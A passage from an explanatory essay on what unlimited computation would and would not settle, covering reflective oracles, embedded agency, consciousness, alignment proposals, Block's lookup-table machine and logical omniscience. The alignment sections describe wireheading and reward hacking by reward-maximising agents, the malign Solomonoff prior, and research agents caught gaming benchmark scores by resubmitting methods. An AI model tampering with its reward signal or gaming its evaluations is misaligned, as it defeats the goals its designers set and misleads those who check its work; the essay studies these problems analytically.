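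The last rule avoids the contradiction behind Turing's halting argument. Suppose T asks the oracle whether T is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, T prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the rule allows a random answer.

In matching pennies, each player asks the oracle which side of the coin is more likely to win. Suppose the oracle's answers led the second player to show heads 60 per cent of the time. Heads would then be better for the first player, who wins when the coins match, so the oracle would have to recommend it every time. But if the first player always shows heads, the second should always show tails, which contradicts the 60 per cent. The answers are consistent only if both players show heads half the time, which is the game's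 only Nash equilibrium.

Leike and colleagues also show that a program can construct a reflective oracle in the limit. The program keeps a table of provisional answers to the first k questions and runs the programs they mention for k steps to look for inconsistencies. It extends the table if it can and otherwise backtracks. The table converges to a reflective oracle. This oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle because its random answers hide too much information.

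Players who don't know the rules of the game can fail to reach equilibrium even with a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give two players of matching pennies priors like the one that kept AIXI at the left button. One player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the rounds and could win them all, but its prior keeps it from deviating. Players who use Thompson sampling do approach an equilibrium.

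Ordinary Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game come close to an equilibrium without this added exploration. The 2016 paper suggested this without a full proof, and Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) prove it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

All these results require the players to share one oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues call critical and find hard to justify. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. One oracle would send them both left and another would send them both right, but if each driver had a different oracle, they could crash. Computing power cannot replace a shared convention, which the drivers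 need before they start to reason.

### The agent inside its world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A robot is more like a character in the game, because its thinking happens in a machine that can overheat or be crushed by a falling anvil.

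AIXI can use a program that stops producing percepts to represent a world in which it dies. But the equation that defines AIXI assumes that the same rule will choose every future action, so AIXI can't represent a blow that leaves it running but alters its calculations. It also can't learn about its own death from experience, because an agent that is still collecting evidence has never died.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant described the general difficulty in *Embedded Agency* (2018), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An *embedded agent* is part of the world it reasons about, and they divide its problems into four groups:

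- **Decisions.** AIXI compares actions by feeding each of them into its model from outside. An embedded agent may be able to work out from its own code which action it will take, and it is then unclear what "if I did otherwise" means.
- **Models of the world.** The agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot store a complete copy of it, especially as the copy would have to include the agent's own memory.
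- **Delegation.** The agent may have to rely on a successor, or a later version of itself, that is more capable than it is.
- **Parts.** The agent is made of parts, and some of them may come to work towards goals of their own.

One problem that would remain is how an agent makes decisions. Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars" and acts on the best outcome it finds. In standard logic, an if-statement is true whenever its first half is false. The agent may therefore find a proof that it would get five dollars by taking the five and nothing by taking the ten. It then takes the five. Since it never takes the ten, the statement "if I take the ten, I get nothing" is true. Searching longer for proofs doesn't prevent this, because the agent may find this one first. Unlimited computation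 does remove the difficulty of modelling the world, but only by making the agent bigger than the world it is supposed to be part of.

The most obvious repair to AIXI is to treat its actions as part of the data. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*. It applies the universal prior to a single sequence of alternating actions and percepts, so the same laws have to explain both. They test it in a very simple world, where each percept is a copy of the action before it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy, although a person or ordinary AIXI would notice the pattern at once.

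Such sequences are not computable, and joint AIXI might never produce one itself, so the result doesn't show that the agent would fail in practice. Rescaling the predictions so that they always add up to 1 fixes the problem in every world without randomness. Whether it also works in random worlds is an open question.

Wyeth and Hutter have more hope for *reflective AIXI*, whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. The agent can consult the same oracle, so it is no more powerful than the worlds it considers, and those worlds can contain other agents like it. A related design, *Self-AIXI*, is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as its environment. It predicts what it will do later and chooses only the next action, instead of planning many steps ahead. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to build a version with consistent beliefs about itself. *Embedded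 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also bases its agents on self-prediction, so that they can reason about others that run similar algorithms.

These designs let an agent include itself in its model of the world, but they do less to address the anvil problem. In reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI, a fixed rule still turns each history into an action, and nothing in the world can break that rule. An earlier proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring treats the agent as a string of bits that the world's program can overwrite. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this proposal seems to include every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that we can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

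### Consciousness

A large enough finite computer could simulate a human brain in full detail, if the brain works by computable laws and somebody supplied the measurements. The simulation would reproduce everything the brain does, including its reports of pain and the colour red. People disagree about whether it would explain what pain feels like.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes "easy" problems from a hard one. The easy problems are to explain how a brain tells stimuli apart, directs attention, controls behaviour and reports on its own states. They may take centuries to solve, but describing the mechanism that performs each function would fully explain it. The *hard problem* is to explain why this activity comes with experience. Chalmers argues that physical theories describe only structure and change, and that we can deduce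 only further facts about structure and change from them. On his view, a simulation would give us more facts of this kind, but none about what red looks like.

Chalmers supports this with the idea of a zombie, a physical duplicate of a person that behaves identically but has no experiences. He claims that the idea contains no contradiction, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited time to look for one. If so, the physical facts do not logically imply the facts about experience, and no amount of computation could derive the second from the first. He still thinks that a simulated brain would probably be conscious. He finds it implausible that, if chips replaced someone's neurons one at a time, their experience would fade while they went on sincerely describing bright colours. On his view, the simulation would be conscious because of a law of nature that links experience to organisation, which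 we would have to add to physics.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its function, meaning its causes and effects. Dennett, the best-known critic of the hard problem, thinks that once all the functions are explained, nothing is left to explain. He compares Chalmers to a vitalist who hears how living things grow, heal and reproduce, and then asks for an explanation of life itself. Chalmers replies that vitalists doubted whether a mechanism could perform those functions, and gave up their view when biologists showed that it could. He already accepts that a mechanism can perform all the functions of the brain.

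Dennett also doubts that anyone can imagine unlimited knowledge. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, a scientist called Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Most people feel that she learns something new when she first sees red. Dennett supposes that her captors try to trick her by showing her a blue banana first. Mary spots the trick because she already knew exactly how blue and yellow would each affect her. If that seems impossible, he says, we have been imagining someone who knows a great deal rather than everything. He thinks people likewise find zombies conceivable only because they leave out most of the detail when they imagine them.

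Dennett's argument weakens the appeal to intuition, but it doesn't show how Mary would deduce what blue looks like from the facts about her brain. He and Chalmers would both expect a complete simulation to explain why people say they are conscious, and why some of them insist that the explanation leaves something out. Dennett thinks this would be the whole explanation, while Chalmers thinks it would still leave out experience. Since they predict the same behaviour from the simulation, we couldn't find out which of them is right by running it.

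## Would unlimited computation make it easy to align an AI with human wishes?

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users want. An unlimited computer could predict the results of a great many plans, but it would still need a goal to choose between them. AIXI, for example, maximises whatever reward it receives, but someone else has to decide what to reward. If people can't say exactly what they want, perhaps the computer could work it out from a complete record of what they have said and done. Some alignment researchers have tried to specify how this would work, partly to identify the steps they can't yet define.

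### Writing the program first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this approach *unbounded analysis*. We try to write a program that would do a task on an impossibly large computer. If we succeed, we may still be decades away from a practical version, as Shannon was with chess. If we fail, we are confused about what the task involves, as Poe was when he argued that no machine could play chess.

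We can easily think we have passed this test when we haven't. An early programmer might have a theory that an ideal chess player always picks the move with the most "goodness". She writes the code that displays the board and reads the opponent's moves, with random numbers as a placeholder for goodness. When she tries to replace them, she finds she has no idea what the code should compute. Yudkowsky thinks people can learn to notice such gaps at a whiteboard, without writing the rest of the program. But nobody can run a program meant for an impossible computer, so mistakes that a trial run would expose may go unnoticed.

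Yudkowsky also warns of two ways to produce a solution from which we learn nothing. One is to simplify the problem until the hard part is gone. Suppose an agent must judge whether a more capable successor will keep its goals. With unlimited power it could simulate the successor exactly, but then it would have to be larger than the successor, and the problem was to judge a more capable one. The other is to hide the hard part in an undefined term. AIXI can't represent an anvil that damages AIXI's own calculations, so a designer might add a term to its equation for "the value of everything my actions do to my hardware". The equation would then look complete, but nobody could write the code for the new term. Yudkowsky's remedy is to state exactly what the easy solution left out and require the next solution to include it.

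In *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment*, Wentworth (2020) compares alignment research to planning a drive from New York to Los Angeles. A petrol car's driver can choose the route first, because filling stations are everywhere, but an electric car's driver may have to plan around the charging stations. Computing power and data are becoming cheap, so he suggests planning around the problems that would remain if both were unlimited. He assumes prediction would not be one of them, because with enough of both we could approximate Solomonoff induction or apply Bayes' rule to detailed models of physics.

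In a reply to a comment, Wentworth calls this method problem relaxation. Removing a constraint cannot make a problem harder, because every solution that worked under the constraint still works without it. A problem that nobody can solve even with unlimited computation is therefore a good candidate for a truly hard problem. But a problem that becomes easy with unlimited computation can still be hard in practice, such as playing perfect chess, which is impossible on a real computer. The argument also assumes that only the person solving the problem gets the extra computation, since giving it to an opponent as well would change the problem.

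### Seizing the reward

AIXI receives its reward as a number through a sensor. An agent that can control the sensor can get reward without doing what its designers meant to encourage. Researchers call this *wireheading*.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the delusion box, an imaginary device that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau used to study reward-maximising agents. The box applies a function d to everything the world sends to the agent, so the agent receives d(o) instead of the observation o. The reward is part of the observation, so an agent that uses the box can receive the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Without the box, its average reward is less than 1. Ring and Orseau conclude that a reward-maximising agent will use the box, and they treat AIXI as a special case, but their arguments are not complete proofs.

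The further ahead an agent plans, the more reason it has to tamper with its reward. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 0.8 a day for cleaning. It suspects it could fix its reward at 1 a day forever, but it would have to spend a day looking for a way, and it would earn nothing that day. If it plans only one day ahead, it will keep cleaning. Over a hundred days, cleaning earns 80, while looking earns 99 if it succeeds and 79.2 if it fails, so the robot should look if it thinks the chance of success is above about 4 per cent. Over a thousand days, a chance of about 0.4 per cent is enough.

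*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, includes a small grid world where one tile lets the agent alter its own sensors. Once it does, every reward it observes is about 10¹⁶, far more than it could earn by following the rules, so stepping on the tile is the best move for an agent that maximises reward.

Wireheading differs from the more familiar kind of reward hacking, in which the sensor works properly but measures the wrong thing. A robot that gets a point for every bag of dirt it fills might empty the bags onto the floor and refill them. A better rule for awarding points could stop this, but it wouldn't stop a robot that rewrites the counter. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) draws this distinction and concludes that preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal.

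Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose that an agent treat reward as evidence about what is valuable instead of as the goal. The agent uses this evidence to learn a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each outcome. A constraint on the agent's actions, defined in terms of its own beliefs, removes the incentive to tamper with its reward sensor, so the designers don't have to list every form of tampering in advance. But the agent must start with some beliefs about how reward relates to value, and the designers can't work out which beliefs it should have just by using a faster computer.

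Another option is to do without rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a broad class of utility functions defined on the agent's history, which contains only its actions and percepts. If we want an AI to make diamonds, we can tell this agent to make its webcam show diamonds, but it can do that by holding a photograph of them in front of the lens.

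### The diamond maximiser

In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks for a program that would make as much diamond as physically possible if run on a large enough computer. He chose diamond because it is much easier to define than human happiness. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and it counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The program's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state. Nobody knows how to write the program, so alignment cannot be hard only because human values are complex.

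An easier version of the problem puts the agent on a hypercomputer that nothing in the world can damage and removes all other agents like it. This avoids most of the problems of embedded agency, but nobody has solved this version either. *Ontology identification* explains why AIXI does not help. The programs that best predict AIXI's percepts may contain a detailed model of the world, but that model could be in any format, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in it.

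Suppose we require every hypothesis to be a simulated universe made of atoms, in the style of physics around 1900. Each atom has a type, and carbon is type 6, so the program can measure diamond by counting the type-6 atoms bonded to exactly four others. This agent, AIXI-atomic, has a goal it can compute. But our universe isn't made of such atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis will be that its universe is made of these atoms and contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent will then try to increase the amount of diamond *outside* the imaginary computer, so it has no reason to make any of the diamonds we wanted.

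Adding quantum universes to the list of hypotheses would not help by itself. If the program looks for type-6 atoms there and finds none, every plan gets the same score of zero in those universes. The agent would then choose its plan based only on the universes with old-fashioned atoms, even if their probability were one in a million.

De Blanc (2011) had already described the general problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's *ontology* is the set of things its model of the world contains. If the agent replaces its model, a goal stated in terms of the old one may no longer have a definite meaning, in which case the agent cannot plan until the goal has one again. A person would translate between the models by just saying that carbon atoms turned out to be nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons. No one has found a general formula for such translations.

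The translation can also depend on values. A chemist who defined carbon before anyone knew about neutrons would have to decide whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, still counts as carbon. Yudkowsky's definition includes it, but another could have excluded it. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. We may know all the facts about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about how much the chimpanzee matters. The agent could ask its programmers, but it would first have to find them in its new model, and its definition of a programmer may depend on the old one.

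The designers might make progress by allowing only hypotheses that describe causes and effects in a format they can read. They could then define diamond partly as "whatever causes these pictures of diamonds". But a hypothesis in that format might still describe a machine running another program that they can't read.

Unlimited computation can't make the problem harder, since a designer can leave the extra power unused. Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written on AI risk, accepts this but argues that assuming unlimited computation directs attention to the wrong questions. AIXI has one complete model of the world, so we ask what happens to its goal when that model changes. A real system would have many models, such as one of wings for designing aircraft and one of atoms for chemistry, and would build the detailed ones to serve goals it already has at a higher level. It would need to connect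 its concept of carbon to its model of the atom just to function, so he expects ordinary AI research to solve the problem.

*Ontology identification* agrees that realistic agents would use models at several levels, but concludes that the problem would arise sooner, because such an agent might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics. Sotala is probably right that a capable system must connect its models well enough to make good predictions. But an agent could predict everything correctly and still count the wrong atoms, because good predictions don't determine whether carbon-14 should be included.

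### Hypotheses that contain agents

Wentworth takes prediction for granted, but Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also worked on reflective oracles, has argued that Solomonoff induction may give dangerous predictions. The argument, which Mark Xu sets out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, concerns an AI that uses the universal prior to predict what a camera will record, and people who make important economic decisions based on its predictions. It runs roughly as follows.

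1. Some of the short programs that the universal prior favours simulate whole universes with simple laws.
2. Intelligent beings who plan for consequences may evolve in some of these universes.
3. If the beings discover that their laws are simple, they can infer that their universe contributes to the universal prior, and that what they do affects predictions made elsewhere.
4. They can look for places where somebody uses the prior to make an important decision and produce a matching sequence of data. They would copy the true data until the decision arrives and then change the data to suit themselves.

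Such a program could have more weight than an honest one if it were shorter. An honest program has to specify our universe and then locate the camera within it. The beings can concentrate on sequences that somebody uses for important decisions, which may take fewer bits. To use invented figures, if the honest program needed 1,000 bits and the other needed 990, the other would start with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight. Critics doubt that the real figures would favour the beings.

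Solomonoff's error bound offers little protection because it allows errors to come late. The beings' program is eliminated after one false prediction, but one may be enough to cause harm if the decision is important. Xu gives the example of deciding which program to write and run next.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the objection that the prior is uncomputable. The beings live inside ordinary programs, so they cannot compute the prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They would have to understand it well enough to manipulate it without being able to use it. One reply is that this is common, because the same problem usually has many algorithms with very different efficiency. The beings might need only a rough approximation, just as a chess program can play well even if it treats the moves deep in its search as random. The critic is not convinced, because an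 approximation of the prior would contain beings who use a cruder approximation, and so on, and nobody has shown that the errors stay small.

Competition could also weaken the effect. Beings from many universes, with opposing aims, would be trying to influence the same decision, so each might gain very little. But if few tried, each would gain a lot, which would attract more. This suggests that some manipulation would remain. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, written by someone who had doubted the argument, gives it some credence but keeps many reservations.

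John Maxwell used this example against Wentworth. The malign prior is a hypothetical problem for Solomonoff induction, which nobody expects to run, and existing algorithms don't show it. Maxwell thinks we need to know whether it would appear in any algorithm given enough power, or only in this one. Wentworth replied that a problem with one unlimited algorithm doesn't show that the task is hard, and that the problem is easy if we can avoid it by not using Solomonoff induction.

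This is a good answer, but it needs an equally powerful predictor that doesn't have the problem. Detailed models of physics might work, if someone could supply the right laws. But *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* claims that Solomonoff induction is not essential to the argument and that a more general one can replace it. If so, choosing a different algorithm may not be enough.

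### Asking a hypothetical person

Christiano also proposed using unlimited computation to define an AI's goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *indirect normativity* for giving an AI a procedure that determines its goal instead of stating the goal directly. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make such a procedure mathematically precise. An exact model of a human brain is placed in a simulated environment with access to enormous computing resources. The simulated person thinks for as long as it takes, perhaps centuries, and then chooses a utility function U. The AI's goal is to maximise U.

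This defines a goal even if nobody runs the simulation. Similarly, the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ is definite, even though nobody can count them. Mathematicians can still estimate it, because they know that about one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime. The hope is that a powerful AI could estimate U the same way. With a large enough finite computer, the AI could run the simulation instead, provided that the simulated person's resources were finite and the deliberation ended.

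Christiano claimed only that this was, as far as he knew, the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. He did not consider it an adequate solution. It puts us in a better position than Yudkowsky's imaginary chess programmer, because we have a program to run once we have the brain model and the environment. But getting these two things right is a large part of the problem.

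Unlimited computation cannot supply the data needed to model a brain. Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned against defining a person as the simplest program that reproduces their behaviour. If the laws of the universe are short, that program might describe the whole universe and contain no information specific to the person. The problem could be worse if a more powerful agent were simulating the person, because the shortest description might then involve the simulator.

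A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), argues that setting up the simulation requires ethical choices. Somebody must decide whether the simulated person should feel hunger, which makes people less charitable and less clear-headed, although suffering may also be a source of empathy. They must also choose whose brain to copy and how long the deliberation should last. The blogger accepts that the person's views might eventually settle and stop depending on such details, but would not risk the future on that. If the final utility function is only slightly wrong, an AI that maximises it could produce a very different world from the one we wanted.

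The AI might also influence the answer. If the simulated person thinks about what the AI will do, the AI has an incentive to act so that the person chooses a U that is easy to maximise. Giving the simulation no input from the outside world blocks direct messages, but the person might still decide to simulate the AI.

*Indirect decision theory* extends the approach to how an agent should choose. It defines the value of a world as how good the paper's author would judge it to be after ideal reflection, and argues that we can also leave the study of decision theory to an AI. But to choose an action, an AI must already have a way to work out what would happen if it took that action. An agent that relies on proofs can get this wrong, as the example of the five-dollar and ten-dollar bills showed. People therefore have to supply an initial method of choosing before they can delegate the study of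 decision theory to an AI.

### A long list of policies

Another argument is meant to show that an aligned AI is at least possible. Suppose there is a limit on how many bits an AI can receive and how many it can send in reply. Whatever its inner workings, we can write its behaviour as a table with one reply for each possible input, and there are only finitely many such tables. For example, an AI that reads 10 bits and answers yes or no has 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ tables, or about 10³⁰⁸. If a group of wise advisers could bring about a good future by giving certain answers, one of the tables contains those answers. An AI that followed this table would bring about the same future, as long as the results depend only on the answers.

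The argument leaves out how to recognise the right table. A large finite computer could list every table, including the one that does the most harm, but it would need a test to tell them apart, and writing that test is the alignment problem again. The argument also doesn't cover goals that no group of advisers could achieve. Critics add that we want a process that stays safe indefinitely as the AI changes itself, which a table of fixed size may not capture. Defenders reply that a very capable AI could choose not to change itself, or to do very little. That would make it harmless, but most people also want an AI to be useful.

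### Alignment by large finite search

Computation can already help align AI when people can supply a test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten well-known faults of language models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent would read earlier results, propose a training method, train a small model for about half an hour and submit it for scoring.

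For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method had closed:

```
share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)
```

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. A method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall, so the agents couldn't succeed by ignoring a difficult test. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

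Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 human researchers who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The data raised the early version's score in simulated conversations to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

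These results are encouraging for faults that people can measure, but we can learn little from them about unlimited computation, because humans chose the faults and built the tests. More search could even make an imperfect test less useful. A computer that tried every possible model would find some that behave perfectly on the benchmarks and badly everywhere else, and nobody could distinguish them from good ones by score alone. Monitors also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

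In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about alignment research that has no such tests. Even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, their results could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor other AIs notice. The developers would then be confident that the next system was safe when it wasn't.

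## Does an answer found by exhaustive search amount to understanding?

### The stored-conversation machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by its conversation. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that would pass by looking up its replies. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. Suppose programmers have stored every one in which one speaker comes across as a sensible person. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence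 of a toaster", even though it would pass the test.

Block compared his machine to a two-way radio. A radio also produces sensible replies, but the intelligence belongs to the person at the other end. In his machine, it belongs to the programmers, who thought of the replies in advance.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) estimates how large the table would have to be. If the judge may type 500 characters at a time, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible messages, most of them gibberish. Requiring mostly common English words reduces this to about 3 × 10³⁶⁷. If the judge sends fifty messages, the table needs more than 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ entries. (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which doesn't match his figures.) The table must also store pauses, because a person would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

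Such a table would not fit in the universe, but it is finite, so a large enough finite computer could hold it. Aaronson points out that computability theory therefore cannot show that no computer could pass the test. Anyone who believes that no computer could pass has to argue that a successful program would need too much time or memory, or would be too long to write.

### A table for addition

The computer scientist Hector Levesque makes a similar comparison with a much simpler task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers. Each number has 10¹⁰ possible values if we allow leading zeros, so a table of all the sums needs 10²⁰⁰ rows, or about 4 × 10¹⁸¹ if we ignore the order of the numbers. The school method needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and an instruction for carrying. It fits on a page and takes roughly two hundred single-digit additions.

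Levesque was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who had argued that someone could follow a rule book for answering questions in Chinese without understanding Chinese. Levesque argued that whether this is possible depends on the book. Someone who looked up sums in the giant table might not know how to add, but the table is too large for anyone to make. A book of sums small enough to exist would have to contain a method for adding, and a person who memorised and followed that method would know how to add.

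Aaronson describes a general form of this reply. If a compact, efficient program could talk like a person, we would have to explain how it did so without the giant table. The natural explanation is that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. On this view, a table that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation understands nothing, while a program that gives the same replies with polynomial resources understands. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to take a position on it.

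The argument has to count time as well as memory. Shannon's complete procedure for chess is a short program, but it chooses its moves by going through about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. Even then, efficiency looks more like a sign of understanding than understanding itself. If we had a computer big enough to hold the table of sums, a child who knew how to carry would still understand addition just as well. The child could also add twenty-one numbers, which the table doesn't cover, and find a misprint in it.

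A search can find the right answer without finding the reason for it, as another of Aaronson's examples shows. The problem is whether 1,001 pigeons can fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. Many standard programs for logical puzzles try one arrangement after another, and researchers have proved that large classes of such methods take exponential time on this problem. An unlimited computer could try all 10³⁰⁰³ ways to assign the pigeons to holes and correctly report that none works. A person sees at once that a thousand holes hold at most a thousand pigeons, and so also knows the answer for 1,002 pigeons and 1,001 holes. A program that counts can use the same argument, so this advantage isn't limited to people.

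### A table made from a mind

McDermott thinks people dismiss Block's machine too quickly because they don't ask where the table came from. Suppose an actor plays Aunt Bertha live. The judge is then talking to a person. Now suppose a vast crowd of actors records a reply to every message the judge might type next, and the machine plays back the one that fits. The judge is still talking to the actors, with a delay. The same seems true if the actors work two messages ahead, or fifty. McDermott therefore rules out any table that actors have filled in, since it would only pass on their intelligence.

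McDermott proposes a different origin for the table. Suppose a program accurately models Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside the question of conscious experience. It runs a loop that reads a message, updates its memory and replies. Compilers, which translate and speed up programs, sometimes "unroll" a loop by writing out its repetitions one after another. A compiler could unroll this loop completely because the conversation lasts only an hour. It would write a separate branch for every possible first message, then for every possible second message after each of those, until only a table of replies was left. Every step preserves the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no step at which the program would stop being intelligent. He concludes that if the model has beliefs and memories, the table does too.

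Levesque's example suggests a problem with this. If we unroll the carrying method for twenty ten-digit numbers, we get the table with 10²⁰⁰ rows. The compiler has to add twenty numbers to fill in each row, so all the adding is done before anyone looks up a sum. In the same way, the compiler can't fill in Aunt Bertha's replies without working out what the model would say in every conversation. By the standard McDermott applied to the actors, the judge would be hearing a recording of the model. Even if no single step of the unrolling removes the intelligence, all the steps together could, just as a man who loses his hairs one at a time still goes bald.

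McDermott has a better argument about memory. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep", the machine moves to a part of the table where the answer to "What's my name?" is "Pradeep". Its position in the table affects everything it says later, much as a memory would. But if the judge says "Michio" instead, the machine moves to a different part, where that answer is stored separately. The table lacks the single method that an ordinary program uses to remember any name.

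A table that passed the test would be overwhelming evidence that something had once worked out the replies, unless it arose by an extremely unlikely coincidence. It would be much weaker evidence that the machine reading the table understood the replies.

### The infinitely powerful intellect

Some philosophers have thought that a powerful enough mind would not need to work anything out. Hans Hahn, a mathematician in the Vienna Circle, wrote in 1933 that an omniscient being needs neither logic nor mathematics. A. J. Ayer took up the idea in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), where he held that the truths of both subjects follow from definitions. An infinitely powerful intellect would take no interest in them, he argued, because it would see at a glance everything its definitions implied, whereas people have to calculate even to confirm that 91 × 79 = 7,189.

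Ayer's being would need at least the power of a halting oracle, and it would have to use that power on infinitely many statements at once. In *propositional logic*, which combines whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if", a large finite computer can determine whether a conclusion follows by checking every combination of true and false. *First-order logic* adds "all" and "some", and, as with the halting problem, no program can decide every case. A halting oracle could, by determining whether the search for a proof ever stops.

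Formal theories of knowledge often assume that ordinary people know everything that follows from the facts they know, an idealisation called *logical omniscience*. On this assumption, anyone who knows the rules of chess knows whether White can force a win.

Aaronson gives an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that makes it difficult to say instead that people know only the consequences they can work out quickly. People who can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591 may be unable to factor 1,591, so it is unclear whether they know its prime factors. Aaronson suggests looking at whole families of questions. These people know a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring.

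Being able to combine any two methods we know into a third doesn't necessarily give us a method for everything, so this proposal need not bring omniscience back. In 1965, Alan Cobham started with a few simple functions, such as addition and multiplication, added rules for combining and repeating them, and showed that this produces exactly the functions a program can compute in polynomial time. Someone could therefore know every method that can be built this way and still, as far as anyone knows, have no fast method for factoring.

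### How can a proof tell us anything new?

Philosophers often measure the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. On this measure, no proof adds information to its premises, because the premises of a valid argument already rule out everything the conclusion rules out. A valid argument can therefore seem unable to tell us anything new. Suppose, for example, that p and q are statements whose four combinations of true and false are equally likely. Together, the premises "p or q" and "not p" leave only the combination in which p is false and q is true, so they carry 2 bits of information. The conclusion q carries 1 bit, and the premises already rule out both of the combinations it rules out.

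D'Agostino (2013), in *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic*, recounts how philosophers have dealt with the question of whether deduction can tell us anything new. Carl Hempel held that a theorem can be new only psychologically, because we hadn't noticed that the axioms contained it. Jaakko Hintikka objected that this makes mathematics a kind of therapy for people who can't see what is in front of them, and in 1973 he called the problem a "scandal of deduction". D'Agostino regards it as another form of the problem of logical omniscience, because if a conclusion contains nothing new, anyone who has the information in the premises should already have the conclusion.

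Hintikka proposed two measures of information, one of which can increase during a proof. But he applied this only to part of first-order logic, and accepted that propositional logic was uninformative because a mechanical method can always decide what follows. D'Agostino and Floridi reply in *The enduring scandal of deduction* (2009) that such a method may be useless in practice. With 100 basic statements, there are 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations of true and false to check. If P and NP differ, no program can decide every case in polynomial time.

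### Reasoning with temporary assumptions

D'Agostino and Floridi look for the source of this difficulty in the kinds of steps that a proof uses. Their simplest system asks what information a reasoner actually has. We may know that a statement is true, know that it is false, or know neither. We can know that "p or q" is true, for example, without knowing which of the two is. The system contains only rules that work directly on what we know, such as these:

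- From "A or B" and "not A", infer B.
- From "if A then B" and A, infer B.
- From "if A then B" and "not B", infer "not A".
- From A, infer "A or B".

These are inferences of depth zero. If we know "p or q" and "not p", the first rule gives us q. D'Agostino and Floridi compare this to an easy step in sudoku, where the numbers already in place leave only one possibility for an empty square.

Now suppose that we know "if p then q" and "if not p then q". It follows that q is true, but none of these rules gets us there, because we don't know whether p is true. We have to reason as follows:

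1. Assume for the moment that p is true. The first premise gives q.
2. Drop that assumption and assume that p is false. The second premise gives q again.
3. One of the two assumptions must be correct, so q is true whichever it is.

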